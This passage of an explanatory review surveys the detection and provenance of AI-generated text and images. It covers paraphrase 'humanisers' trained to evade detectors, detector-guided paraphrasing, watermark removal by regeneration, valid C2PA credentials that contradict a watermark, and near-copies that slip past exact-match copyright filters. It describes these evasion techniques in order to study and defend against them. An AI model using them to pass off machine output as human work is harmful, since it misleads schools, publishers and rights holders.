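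A larger store is more likely to contain something that resembles an innocent text, so keeping the false positive rate at 1 percent requires a stricter match. When Krishna and colleagues increased a store of Wikipedia-style passages from 1 million to 15 million, detection of paraphrases fell from 90.0 to 80.4 percent. For passages in the style of Project Gutenberg's books, it fell only from 98.3 to 97.3 percent. A popular service can produce 15 million outputs within days, so the detection rate in practice could be considerably lower. The search also needs about 50 tokens of text to work well.

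Storage is a smaller obstacle than privacy. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that keeping all of ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. But the provider would have to keep everyone's responses and let strangers search them indirectly. The method also cannot cover models that people download and run themselves, because no provider sees their output.

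### Forensic detectors and "humanised" text

Forensic detectors often remain accurate against paraphrasers that aren't designed to evade them. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a small paraphrasing model lowered three detectors' scores by 0.3 to 5.2 points out of 100. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, fell from 96.8 to 95.3 on news summaries by an open Llama model. These drops are much smaller than DetectGPT's collapse in 2023, partly because detectors have improved and partly because the paraphraser was much weaker.

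"Humanising" means rewriting machine text so that detectors take it for human writing. Researchers now train models to do this directly. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a paraphraser trained to evade detectors while staying close to the original meaning. In a test on 640 AI-written texts, it evaded one detector, MAGE, 73 to 76 percent of the time. The paraphrases scored about 0.85 for similarity to the originals on an automatic scale where 1 is a perfect match. Rewording the paraphrasing instruction made little difference, so the ability comes mainly from the training.

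An obvious response is to train detectors on paraphrased text, as RADAR's developers did by training it in competition with a paraphraser. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) found that simple paraphrasing made RADAR better at recognising machine text. But when another detector guided the choice of wording, detection rates fell sharply for RADAR and the other seven detectors in the study. The attack worked with every guiding detector the researchers tried, so an evader may not need access to the detector that a school or publisher uses.

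In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), participants had the code that produced the altered texts, so they knew which alterations to expect. The two winning teams detected 97.7 percent of the machine-written texts. Look-alike characters were the hardest alteration to counter, with a detection rate of 49.2 percent, although a program can counter them by standardising the characters before analysing the text. Paraphrasing and synonym replacement also remained difficult, and no comparable clean-up exists for them. The organisers suggest that detectors have to learn the features of each kind of rewritten text, which may be quite unlike ordinary machine writing.

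The choice of training examples therefore matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector trained on paraphrases from a small model, excluding any that score below 0.85 for similarity to the original. This filter removes rewrites that change the meaning, but it also leaves few of the heavy rewrites that an evader might accept in the training data. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a set of tests in several languages, covers a wider range, including translation into another language and back, and a paraphraser tuned on pairs of human and machine texts.

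### Image and audio watermarks

Image watermarks generally survive ordinary handling better than text watermarks survive rewriting. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) embedded Meta's 256-bit Pixel Seal watermark in 500 AI-generated images. The detector accepts the watermark if at least 75 percent of its bits match. After compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot, at least 90 percent of the bits still matched in every image.

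A false positive is practically impossible at this threshold, provided the bits behave like independent coin tosses. An unmarked image should match on about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 192 matches is eight standard deviations above that average.

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) distinguishes deliberate watermark removal by small edits, such as added noise, from removal by regeneration, in which a second generative model produces a near copy without the mark. Nemecek and colleagues report that the winning entry in a watermark removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference used regeneration to remove a variety of marks while keeping the images' visual quality high. They also cite UnMarker (2025), which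 its developers, Kassis and Hengartner, present as a universal attack on defensive image watermarks.

Adding a watermark during generation doesn't necessarily prevent its removal. Fritz notes that methods like Stable Signature, which adjusts an image generator so that all its outputs carry a fixed signature, are often less robust to regeneration. Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image starts, resists some attacks. But a neural network can easily learn the pattern from marked images, and an attacker can then use that network to guide an attack.

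*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how much image quality is lost when an attacker tries to remove a watermark built into the generator. It tests the mark against two neural-network compression programs, which tend to discard detail that viewers won't miss. An attacker could weaken the mark only by lowering the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images match, by more than 3 decibels. A 3-decibel loss means the average squared difference between the images doubles. Training the mark to withstand one program also made it more robust to the other, which suggests that the protection isn't specific to a single attack. However, neither program was designed to remove watermarks, so a purpose-built remover might damage the image less.

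Outsiders can only partly test the watermarks that companies use in practice. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's SynthID checkers for text, images and audio answered only yes or no, without a score. Researchers can count how often an alteration defeats such a checker, but they can't tell whether a mark that survived was barely detectable or whether one that went undetected left a faint signal that Google could still find. This especially limits independent testing of audio, because the study includes no audio counterpart to the open-source version of SynthID-Text, which gives researchers a score.

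### A valid credential that contradicts the watermark

Someone may be able to pass off an AI image as human work without removing its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues attached signed credentials to two copies of each of their 500 watermarked images. One credential labeled the image as AI-generated, while the other recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Both were cryptographically valid, because the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

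They then submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website. The website labelled it as AI-generated or as edited by a human, depending on which credential was attached, and didn't check for the watermark. It warned that the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate was unrecognised, but a certificate from a trusted company would avoid that warning. Another weakness, according to Fritz, is that C2PA accepts signatures made with expired or even revoked certificates.

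The same contradiction can arise when no one intends to deceive. Nemecek and colleagues describe a person who opens a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, retouches it and exports it with a credential that mentions only the retouching. Neither record is false, but a viewer who sees only the credential will probably conclude that a person made the image.

Their remedy is to check the credential and the watermark together and flag any image that has an AI watermark but a valid credential that doesn't mention AI. This check classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly. In 2,000 of those images, the watermark contradicted the credential, and they had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot 1,500 of these before signing.

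The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used a single robust watermark and had access to its detector. A news organisation would need access to every major provider's detectors. The cross-check also fails if someone removes the watermark and then attaches the misleading credential, because there is no longer a contradiction to detect. Nemecek and colleagues consider that outcome arguably more dangerous.

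A conflict between an image's watermark and its credential doesn't show which one is wrong. If a forger adds an AI watermark to a genuine photograph with an honest credential, the cross-check gives the same warning as it does for a disguised AI image. The check is therefore best used to select images for closer review, where reviewers can use the original file or the photographer's account to decide which record is right.

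### Identifying the model from fine texture

An image without a watermark may still be traceable to the model that made it. Image generators leave faint regularities in the fine texture of their output, much as a camera's sensor leaves a characteristic pattern of noise. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to recognise these regularities from the image alone. The network divides the image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores every candidate model on each square and averages the scores.

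The network identified the correct generator for 98.9 percent of images from 25 generators given the same captions, compared with 62.0 percent for the best earlier method tested and 4 percent for random guessing. On a more varied collection from 27 generators, including commercial ones, its accuracy was 95.0 percent. Small squares work better than large ones mainly because they provide more votes per image.

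In these tests, the correct generator was always among the options. A network trained this way will attribute even a photograph to one of its 25 generators, unless it can also reject unfamiliar images. Livne and colleagues tested this by training a network on 17 generators and adding images from ten others. The network's confidence indicated fairly well whether it had seen a generator before. The network did worst with modified versions of familiar models, which it confidently assigned to a closely related model. People often share such modified versions online, so this weakness would matter in practice.

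To test robustness, Livne and colleagues trained a version on both clean and degraded images. It identified 98.0 percent of clean images correctly and tolerated compression, resizing, cropping and moderate blur, but heavy blur caused the most trouble. They didn't test it against deliberate evasion, which they describe as an important open task.

Their other experiments suggest that evasion would be possible. Accuracy collapsed when they filtered out fine detail, although this also makes an image less sharp. When they added a generated image's fine texture to a real photograph, the network increasingly attributed the photograph to that generator as they strengthened the texture. When they added the texture to an image from another generator, it increasingly displaced that image's own pattern. A forger could therefore try to make one company's image look like another's. Unlike a watermark,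 the texture has no secret key to prevent copying.

### Traces left by removal

An investigator who finds no watermark in a text would like to know whether it ever had one. The evidence that removing a watermark leaves traces is mostly indirect. Ng and colleagues suggest looking for texts that combine a borderline watermark score with poor quality, since crude word replacement produces many grammatical errors. Applied to essays, however, this approach would make people still learning the language look suspicious and would miss the fluent output of a good paraphraser.

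Paraphrasing models also leave patterns in text that can help detectors. Simple paraphrasing made text easier for RADAR to recognise, and Krishna and colleagues saw the same effect with RankGen, a program that scores how well a passage continues from its prompt. RankGen flagged 13.5 percent of GPT-2's original passages and 28.5 percent of the most heavily paraphrased ones. They think the rate rose because the paraphrases fitted the prompts less well.

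Traces of paraphrasing don't prove that a text ever carried a watermark. Someone who writes an essay and asks a program to improve the wording may leave the same traces as someone who uses one to disguise a chatbot's essay. Tamim and Khan's detector flagged 5.4 percent of paraphrased human texts, so rewriting can itself lead to false accusations.

Regenerating an image might replace one model's texture with another's. Livne and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, because added texture displaced the original pattern, but they didn't test images that had gone through a watermark remover. If so, an investigator could still tell that a generative model had processed the picture. But the texture would point to the remover's model, and the investigator couldn't use it to distinguish an AI image from a real photograph if both had gone through the same remover.

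### Real attackers, secret keys and several detectors

Most of these experiments use one automatic method and score the result automatically. A person with a single essay to disguise can read the result, restore missing facts, correct errors and try again, so a careful person may lose less quality than the experiments report. Computing time is no obstacle for one essay, since Ng and colleagues' attacks on SynthID-Text took about six minutes per text on a home graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 texts would take about 42 days on one card, not counting proofreading.

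Some experimental designs favour the detector instead. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) sets its thresholds using texts altered in the same way as the test texts. In practice, whoever runs a detector doesn't know which paraphraser, if any, an evader has used.

Laboratory tests also differ from real use because deployed watermarks have secret keys and settings. Outside researchers mostly test open-source versions of SynthID-Text with their own keys and thresholds. Liang and colleagues' detector recognised 99.8 percent of unaltered watermarked texts, while Tamim and Khan's recognised 20 percent. These results for nominally the same watermark differ too much for either to be a dependable estimate for Gemini or Claude. Evaders face the same uncertainty, since a method that works on the open-source version might fail against a deployed detector with a different threshold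 or a more sensitive test.

Organisations can also use several detectors together. Liang and colleagues paired each watermark's own detector with a general classifier, and after heavier paraphrasing, fewer than 7 percent of texts escaped both. But they trained the classifier to distinguish one model's watermarked text from ChatGPT's unmarked text, which stood in for human writing. The classifier may have learned to tell the two models apart, and could do much worse on text written by people. Flagging a text when either detector gives a positive result also raises the false positive rate, to as much as 2 percent if each detector's own rate is 1 percent.

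An evader can use the second detector to guide changes to a text. When Liang and colleagues altered 500 texts to fool the general classifier, the detection rates of most of the watermarks' own detectors also fell below 10 percent, although the texts changed more than they did under ordinary paraphrasing. Retrieval would be harder to defeat this way because it depends on content rather than wording. None of these studies tests a determined person against a watermark detector, a forensic detector and a retrieval system at once.

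## Experiments on tracing images to training data and filtering by a threshold

A generated image with no watermark and no recognisable texture may still depend on particular works in the training data. Dai and Gifford tested this in an August 2026 study by removing works one source at a time. They found that, with enough training data, leaving out any one image, person or artist often makes almost no difference to what a model generates. The experiments support this finding well at the scales they cover. Attribution-threshold filtering would release only images that barely change when any one source is left out, but it guarantees less than it appears to.

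### Leaving out one source

For each unit of training data (an image, a person's pictures or an artist's works), Dai and Gifford ask what the model would have generated from the same prompt and random starting noise if that unit had been left out of training. A model trained on the work of 744 artists has 744 alternative versions of every picture, each with one artist left out.

If y is the original and yᵢ is the version generated without unit i, the counterfactual radius is

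CR(y) = the largest value of d(y, yᵢ) over all units i,

where d measures how far apart two images are. If leaving out three artists one at a time changes a picture by 2, 3 and 9, its radius is 9. A radius near zero means that the model didn't need any single unit to produce the picture. It gives no information about what would happen if two units were missing at once.

Dai and Gifford mainly used a geometric distance between images. They scaled both images to 256 by 256 pixels, summed the squared differences in pixel values and took the square root. Because two pictures of the same scene can differ in many pixels, they also used a semantic distance from OpenCLIP, a model that represents images with similar content by similar lists of numbers. Two further measures gave the same overall result.

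### A model with parts that can be switched off

To avoid retraining for every missing artist, Dai and Gifford trained several diffusion models (generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step), each on a different selection of the data, and averaged their predictions at every step. To see what this ensemble would produce without a particular artist's work, they switched off every model trained on it, which they call ablation. The remaining models were not trained on that work, so the result is exact, unlike earlier estimates of influence.

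The data has to be divided so that removing one artist doesn't also remove another. Suppose an ensemble has four components and each artist's work goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six artists can each have a different pair. If one artist's work went to components 1 and 2, switching those off leaves 3 and 4. Every other pair includes 3 or 4, so the other five artists still influence the model.

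With n components and each unit assigned to half of them, the number of units an ensemble can separate is

n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!).

This gives 6 units for 4 components, 252 for 10 and 705,432 for 22. Each additional component roughly doubles the number of units, so the number of components needed for N units grows only in proportion to log N. For a billion units, 33 components would be enough. Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem shows that no other way of assigning units to the same number of components can separate more units.

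Ablation changes the size of the ensemble as well as its training data. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, most ensembles had 22 components and each removal switched off about half of them, so a large radius may partly reflect the smaller ensemble. A small radius is harder to dispute, because a model that never saw the unit has produced nearly the same picture.

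The method works only for parts of the system in the ensemble. In the 2024 version, the artwork models used Stable Diffusion's ready-made program to compress and expand images. That program was trained on a vast collection that may include some of the same works, and switching off components of the ensemble can't remove its influence. For faces, Dai and Gifford also trained their own compression program on images they kept out of the ensembles' training data.

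Ensembles produce images of about the same quality as ordinary diffusion models. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary models on the same data for comparison, and the two types' scores on a standard quality measure rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did worse than the ordinary models when trained on little data, where their images were blurry, and better when trained on more.

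### How the radius shrinks as the training data grows

The main experiment used 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, which include handwritten digits, clothing, faces and artworks. A unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and averaged their radii.

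The average radius fell as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. It roughly follows an inverse power law, so multiplying the number of training images by a given factor divides the radius by about the same amount each time. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounts for 85 percent of the variation between ensembles for geometric distance (R² = 0.85) and 59 percent for semantic distance (R² = 0.59). The decline in semantic distance is clear despite the weaker fit.

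Some decline is expected, since *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that one missing example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. Dai and Gifford addressed this by dividing a collection of digits into 96 units and always removing one, which took away about 1 percent of the data, or roughly three images from a set of 256 and 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius was still smaller for the larger set. The result also doesn't depend on how often the model sees each image, because the radius was smaller with 162,770 faces than with 10,627 after the same number of passes through the data.

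The pattern also held in models that respond to text prompts, which are closer to commercial generators. The pattern is also notable because the radius is a maximum, and a larger training set usually has more units to remove, which gives more chances of finding one whose removal matters.

To check that ablation hadn't caused the effect, Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment by training ordinary models from scratch. For a set of 256 digits, they trained one model on all the images and 256 more that each left out one image. They did the same for a set of 1,024, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

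However, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that when a model is retrained without one example, random differences between training runs often outweigh the effect of removing it. Ablation avoids this problem because it leaves the remaining components unchanged.

The 2024 version of the study compared ablation and retraining in more detail, on sets of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore gave similar results overall, but this doesn't show that they identify the same influential images for a given picture.

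All of this evidence comes from small models. Commercial generators can train on about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the study. In 2024, Dai and Gifford extended their fitted curve to 100 million images and predicted a radius too small for people to notice. The trend is good reason to expect small radii at that scale, but a curve fitted to small experiments can't show how many individual images will be exceptions.

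Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which commercial-scale models produced near-identical copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that generates ten million images a day would produce about ten such copies.

### When the closest match is the wrong source

People usually look for the source of a generated picture by finding the work it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the closest match from the training data and generating the picture again. If the new picture still resembled the removed work more than any other, they concluded that the work couldn't have caused the resemblance.

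Removing an unrelated work from the training set can also change which match is closest, so the researchers corrected for this. If the closest match stays the same in 60 percent of cases when it is itself removed and in 80 percent when some other work is removed, the false attribution rate is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent. The measured rate rose with the size of the training set.

An image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled a 15th-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed considerably when Dai and Gifford removed Campin's work. An image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones but stayed largely the same when they removed all his paintings.

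Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license photographs, concludes that creators should stop building legal cases on resemblance. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Some training image is always the closest, even when it isn't very close, so the false attribution rate mostly describes ordinary outputs with no obvious original. A near-perfect copy of a distinctive photograph is much stronger evidence that the photograph was in the training data in some form, even if the model could have produced the copy without one particular file.

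### The filter and its cost

Gifford thinks companies should adopt methods such as attribution-threshold filtering. Unlike a resemblance filter, attribution-threshold filtering tests whether a picture depends on any one source, whatever the picture looks like.

The strictest threshold is a radius of zero, which requires the image to stay exactly the same whichever unit is missing. Ordinary images almost never meet it because tiny variations are unavoidable, so Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on handwritten digits in which every pixel was either black or white. Of the 3,731 digits they generated, 14 (about one in 267) had a radius of zero.

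At that rate, a provider would need 267 attempts on average to find a picture that passes, and about 800 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Fourteen successes are too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 160 to one in 490.

Each attempt also requires a test. According to the 2024 version, this ensemble had 20 components, and Dai and Gifford sorted 59,984 digits at random into 190 units of about 316 digits each. Every unit went to two components, and 190 is exactly the number of pairs that 20 components allow. Measuring one radius therefore takes 191 generations: the original and 190 alternatives. The expected cost of one released picture is

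267 × 191 ≈ 51,000 generations.

A sensible filter would need fewer generations, because it could reject a picture as soon as one removal changed it. In the best case, every rejected picture would fail on the first removal tested, and the total would be about 720 generations. The actual total lies between these figures and depends on how many removals it typically takes to change a picture.

A looser threshold would let more pictures pass, and attribution decay should help too. But each picture that passes still needs a full set of tests. With a million artists as separate units and one second per generation, testing one picture would take more than 11 days on one machine. Combining artists into larger units reduces the number of tests and is still a valid check for each artist, since removing a unit removes every artist in it. However, removing more work at once is more likely to change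 the picture, so fewer pictures would pass.

Dai and Gifford also developed a shortcut that measures how the picture responds to small changes in each component's weight and uses this to estimate the effect of switching components off. For 22 components, it takes about 22 extra passes, however many artists there are. They report that it predicts ablation accurately, but it behaved differently from full ablation in their comparison on 384 images. The eight images it ranked most influential included one of the eight closest matches in 838 of 1,024 cases, compared with 272 for full ablation. A provider could use the shortcut to discard poor candidates, but couldn't base a guarantee on it because it only estimates the effect of ablation.

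The provider must also build its generator as an ensemble from the start, because the method can't switch off one artist's influence in an ordinary model. Someone has to choose the distance measure and the threshold, and Dai and Gifford said in 2024 that the right choices depend on the context.

That choice can hide a localised copy. Suppose a generated image, 256 pixels square, contains an artist's logo, 32 pixels square, which disappears when the artist's work is removed. The logo covers one sixty-fourth of the image, so the geometric distance is only an eighth of what it would be if the whole image changed as strongly. The image could pass even though the logo depends entirely on one artist.

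### Two copies of the same work

A more basic objection comes from analyzing the definition of the radius, not from an experiment. Suppose two museums publish nearly identical photographs of the same painting, both photographs are in the training data as separate units, and the model reproduces the painting. If either photograph were missing, the model could have learned the painting from the other. Removing either one alone therefore doesn't change the output, so the output's radius is close to zero and the filter releases a copy of the painting as unattributable.

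Other researchers have shown the same weakness in simpler settings. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a model that needs only one example of each type of data. It proves that if every type has at least two examples, leave-one-out gives every example a value of zero, although the model would fail without any data. In an illustration from *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), removing a point from a cluster of similar points changes nothing, and only an isolated point receives credit.

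Both papers compare this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. An example's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes when the examples are added in every possible order. If the museums' photographs are interchangeable, whichever is added first provides the painting and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives half the credit. With ten copies, each would receive a tenth. The painting therefore still receives credit, but an exact calculation involves every possible combination of examples, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional example.

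Treating all of an artist's work as one unit solves the problem only if the unit includes every copy. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai what would happen if a company removed everything by David Hockney from its training data. Dai said that the answer would be speculative, but that a model might still produce something like Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the data contained traces of it, such as parodies or photographs in which the painting appears. Kaptur makes the same point about ablation, which removes a file but not reproductions of the work elsewhere in the data.

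Dai and Gifford deleted exact duplicates before their test with black-and-white digits, but near-duplicates are harder to find. The test sorted the digits into 190 units at random, so two near-duplicates had only about a 1 in 190 chance of being in the same unit. The test therefore couldn't rule out that near-duplicates explain some of the 14 successes, though this doesn't show that they do.

Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes attribution decay, because the features that matter to a model occur in many places in a large training set and losing any one place has little effect. They add that deleting duplicates, which researchers generally expect to reduce memorisation, might also make outputs easier to attribute. If both expectations are right, the filter is least able to detect dependence on the works that a model is most likely to memorise, because these often appear many times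 in its data and the test removes one copy at a time.

A provider also decides how to divide the data into units. It could lower the measured radius by keeping duplicates or splitting one artist's work between several units. Anyone auditing the filter would need to examine the list of units as well as the radii.

Removing two units at a time would address works with two copies but miss those with three, and 190 units make 17,955 pairs to test. The ensemble also isn't built for joint removals. In the four-component example, removing one artist assigned to components 1 and 2 and another assigned to 3 and 4 would leave no model. A larger ensemble with a different assignment could avoid this but would require more computation.

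Finding near-copies before training and putting them in the same unit would take less work. But the provider would have to find them by resemblance, which brings back the judgement about similarity that the counterfactual test was meant to replace.

### A filter that depends on the same data

The second objection also rests on analysis. The radius measures how a picture the model has already generated would change if one work were missing from the training data. But the filter also selects which picture to release, and that selection depends on the training data too.

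Suppose the threshold is 10. The first candidate changes by 12 when one particular painting is missing and by at most 6 when anything else is missing. Its radius is 12, so the filter rejects it. The second candidate has a radius of 8, so the filter releases it.

If the painting had never been in the training data, the first attempt would have produced a somewhat different picture, and the filter would not have had that painting to test. If every other work still mattered little, this picture would have passed, and the provider would have released it without generating a second candidate. The painting therefore determined which of two unrelated pictures the user received, although removing it would have changed the released picture by at most 8.

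A picture that passed might also fail if one work were missing from the training data. For example, a copy of the painting passes while both museum photographs are in the data, because either photograph can replace the other. If the first were missing, removing the second would leave the model without the painting, so the same copy would have a large radius and the filter would reject it.

The basic test can't detect this, because it would have to measure the radius again in a model that already lacks one work, which means removing two works at once. A provider could instead repeat all the generating and filtering for each missing unit. At about 51,000 generations per full run, the original run and 190 repetitions would take nearly ten million generations for one black-and-white digit.

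How much this matters depends on what the guarantee is for. A painting can affect which picture a filter selects without contributing any content to it, so an artist complaining of copying might have no reason to care. Dai and Gifford also suggest that attribution decay protects the privacy of people whose photographs are in the training data. But if one person's photographs can determine which output appears, the output may reveal something about whether they were in the data, even if it looks nothing like them. A low radius doesn't exclude this risk, though the risk may be small.

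### Attributing pictures to groups

Dai and Gifford's results apply to single units, and they say that attribution to larger groups may still work. A model may not need any one artist's work, but Dai told Yavuz that a company that removed every piece of artwork from the data would have no model.

This also explains how other researchers can report progress toward a goal that Dai and Gifford consider practically impossible. They usually test their methods by removing a large set of supposedly influential images and checking whether the output changes, so most methods don't have to find one responsible image. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024), for example, describes a method that makes a model unlearn a generated picture and looks for the training images that the model then handles differently. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues,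 2025) describes a faster search for influential images, based on the results of a slow unlearning method.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) attributes generated pictures to groups of training data, such as an artistic style. The method takes a model trained on all the data and briefly trains it further to weaken what it learned from one group, then estimates how much less probable the generated picture has become. It repeats this for every group and ranks the groups by the size of the drop.

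Murata and colleagues test whether removing a group makes a given picture less likely under the model, whereas Dai and Gifford's counterfactual radius depends on whether the picture generated from the same starting noise changes. Removing a group could make a picture much less likely overall even if one particular noise pattern still produced it.

Murata and colleagues checked the rankings against models trained without the group in question. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, such as cars and horses, the category GUDA ranked most influential matched the retraining result for 72.7 percent of 2,048 generated pictures. A ranking based on resemblance matched for 66.2 percent, and guessing would match for 10 percent. GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining.

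Pictures were harder to attribute to artistic styles. Among 16 styles, GUDA's choice of the most influential one matched that of the retrained models for 45.6 percent of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8 percent for resemblance. GUDA did much better than chance, but it still picked the wrong style for more than half of the pictures. When Murata and colleagues added up the scores for each style from the image-level method in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, the top style matched for only 4.7 percent of pictures, slightly worse than guessing.

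These groups are also large. Each category of photographs made up a tenth of the data, and each style had 400 of about 24,000 images. By comparison, Dai and Gifford's largest art collection had 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, an average of about 24 each. GUDA's success with a whole style is therefore compatible with the finding that most individual artists make no detectable difference.

The comparison with retrained models also has a weakness. For the styles, Murata and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on many images, instead of training from scratch. Their retrained models lacked a style only in the added data, and might already have learned a style such as Cubism from the original training. GUDA also compares groups with one another, so one group always ranks first, even if none had much influence.

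Such scores would also be difficult to use for paying artists, because Murata and colleagues don't assume that the scores can be added together. Two similar styles may each receive little credit because each can partly replace the other, as with the two photographs of one painting. Murata and colleagues suggest Shapley-style methods as a future improvement.

### Other ways to establish copying

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would show whether an output resembles a protected work through copying or coincidence. He thinks Dai and Gifford's results give reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying.

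The difficulty is greatest when the output is only loosely similar to a work. If it is nearly identical to a distinctive picture, coincidence is unlikely whatever its radius. Training records could then show whether the data included that picture or a reproduction of it. Kaptur argues that companies need to create such records before training, because nobody can use the finished model to trace an output back to its source. The records can establish that a model had the opportunity to copy a work, but not how much the work contributed to a particular picture.

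According to MIT, it is an open question whether attribution decay occurs in language models. Dai and Gifford expect that it might, since they think redundancy in the data causes it, but they tested only diffusion models. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will treat a language model as containing a copy of a work only if people can easily extract the work from it. Duplicates in the training data wouldn't defeat that test, because it doesn't depend on which copy the model learned from.

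## Filters that block outputs resembling copyrighted works

A resemblance filter compares each output with protected works and blocks any that are too similar. It takes much less computation than attribution-threshold filtering, because the provider doesn't need to work out what the model would have produced without each work. GitHub lets users of Copilot, its programming assistant, block suggestions that match public code, and Anthropic has agreed in a lawsuit to keep the safeguards meant to stop Claude from reproducing song lyrics. But a filter can miss a copy that differs enough from the original work.

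### Matching exact wording

The simplest filters look for long runs of identical text. If a filter finds one, the provider can withhold the output or generate another and check again. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that generating again doesn't help when the model has memorised a passage too well. If a model gives the same protected lyric in 99 percent of its answers to a prompt, the provider needs 100 attempts on average to get anything else.

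Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the model has to choose another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte training set, storing only the runs that recur took 1.6 gigabytes, and storing every run would have taken 40.5.

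A model can pass this filter by changing one token in every ten and copying the rest. Ippolito and colleagues saw this happen when they prompted open models with the first 50 tokens of passages from the models' training data. The filter made the continuations less similar to the originals on average, but some were still close copies with an occasional synonym, misspelling or change in punctuation. Without the filter, a looser measure of similarity found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did, so up to half of the passages it found would have passed an exact-match filter. They warn that the looser measure misses some memorised passages and wrongly flags others as memorised.

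They also tested Copilot, whose filter at the time blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with the training code. When the prompt was in a different style, Copilot reproduced a famous function with superficial changes. Some near copies also got through with ordinary prompts because the model changed capital letters or spacing, or made small errors, so a programmer could receive copied code without trying to evade the filter. GitHub may have improved the filter since 2022, but any filter that checks only for exact matches has this weakness.

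Matching shorter runs of text would catch more copies but also block common phrases. A filter that allows for small differences avoids some of the problem, but the provider must decide how similar an output must be before it is blocked. Ippolito and colleagues expect this to become a cat-and-mouse game, since nobody can list every style in which a capable model might rewrite a passage.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the work

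Under US law, someone who claims copying must show that the other party had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, so two poets who independently write the same poem haven't copied each other. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns the access requirement into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness, which requires an output to be almost as likely under a model that never had access to the work.

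For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, output y and work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

The left side is the probability that the model gives output y in answer to prompt x, and k is a number of bits. If k is 0, no output is more likely than it would be under the safe model, and each additional bit doubles the permitted probability. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all outputs similar to C. If the safe model would produce something substantially similar to a song once in a billion answers, and k is 10, the real model does so at most 1,024 times in a billion, or about once in a million.

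Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 100 percent. In an example based on theirs, each model has memorised one song and sings it half the time:

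| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Song B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never produces either song, although both of the models it combines often do. Every other output is twice as likely as it was in those models, so k is 1.

A more practical version is a filter that draws an output from an ordinary model and releases it only if it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under each half-trained model. Otherwise, the filter draws again. Rejecting candidates makes the remaining outputs more likely, and the guarantee includes this increase, while the counterfactual radius does not. With a threshold of 3 bits (k = 3) and half of the candidates rejected, the guarantee is 4 bits, or a factor of 16.

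Duplicates are a problem here too if copies of Song A end up in both halves of the data. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, or grouping works by content or author so that related works stay in the same half.

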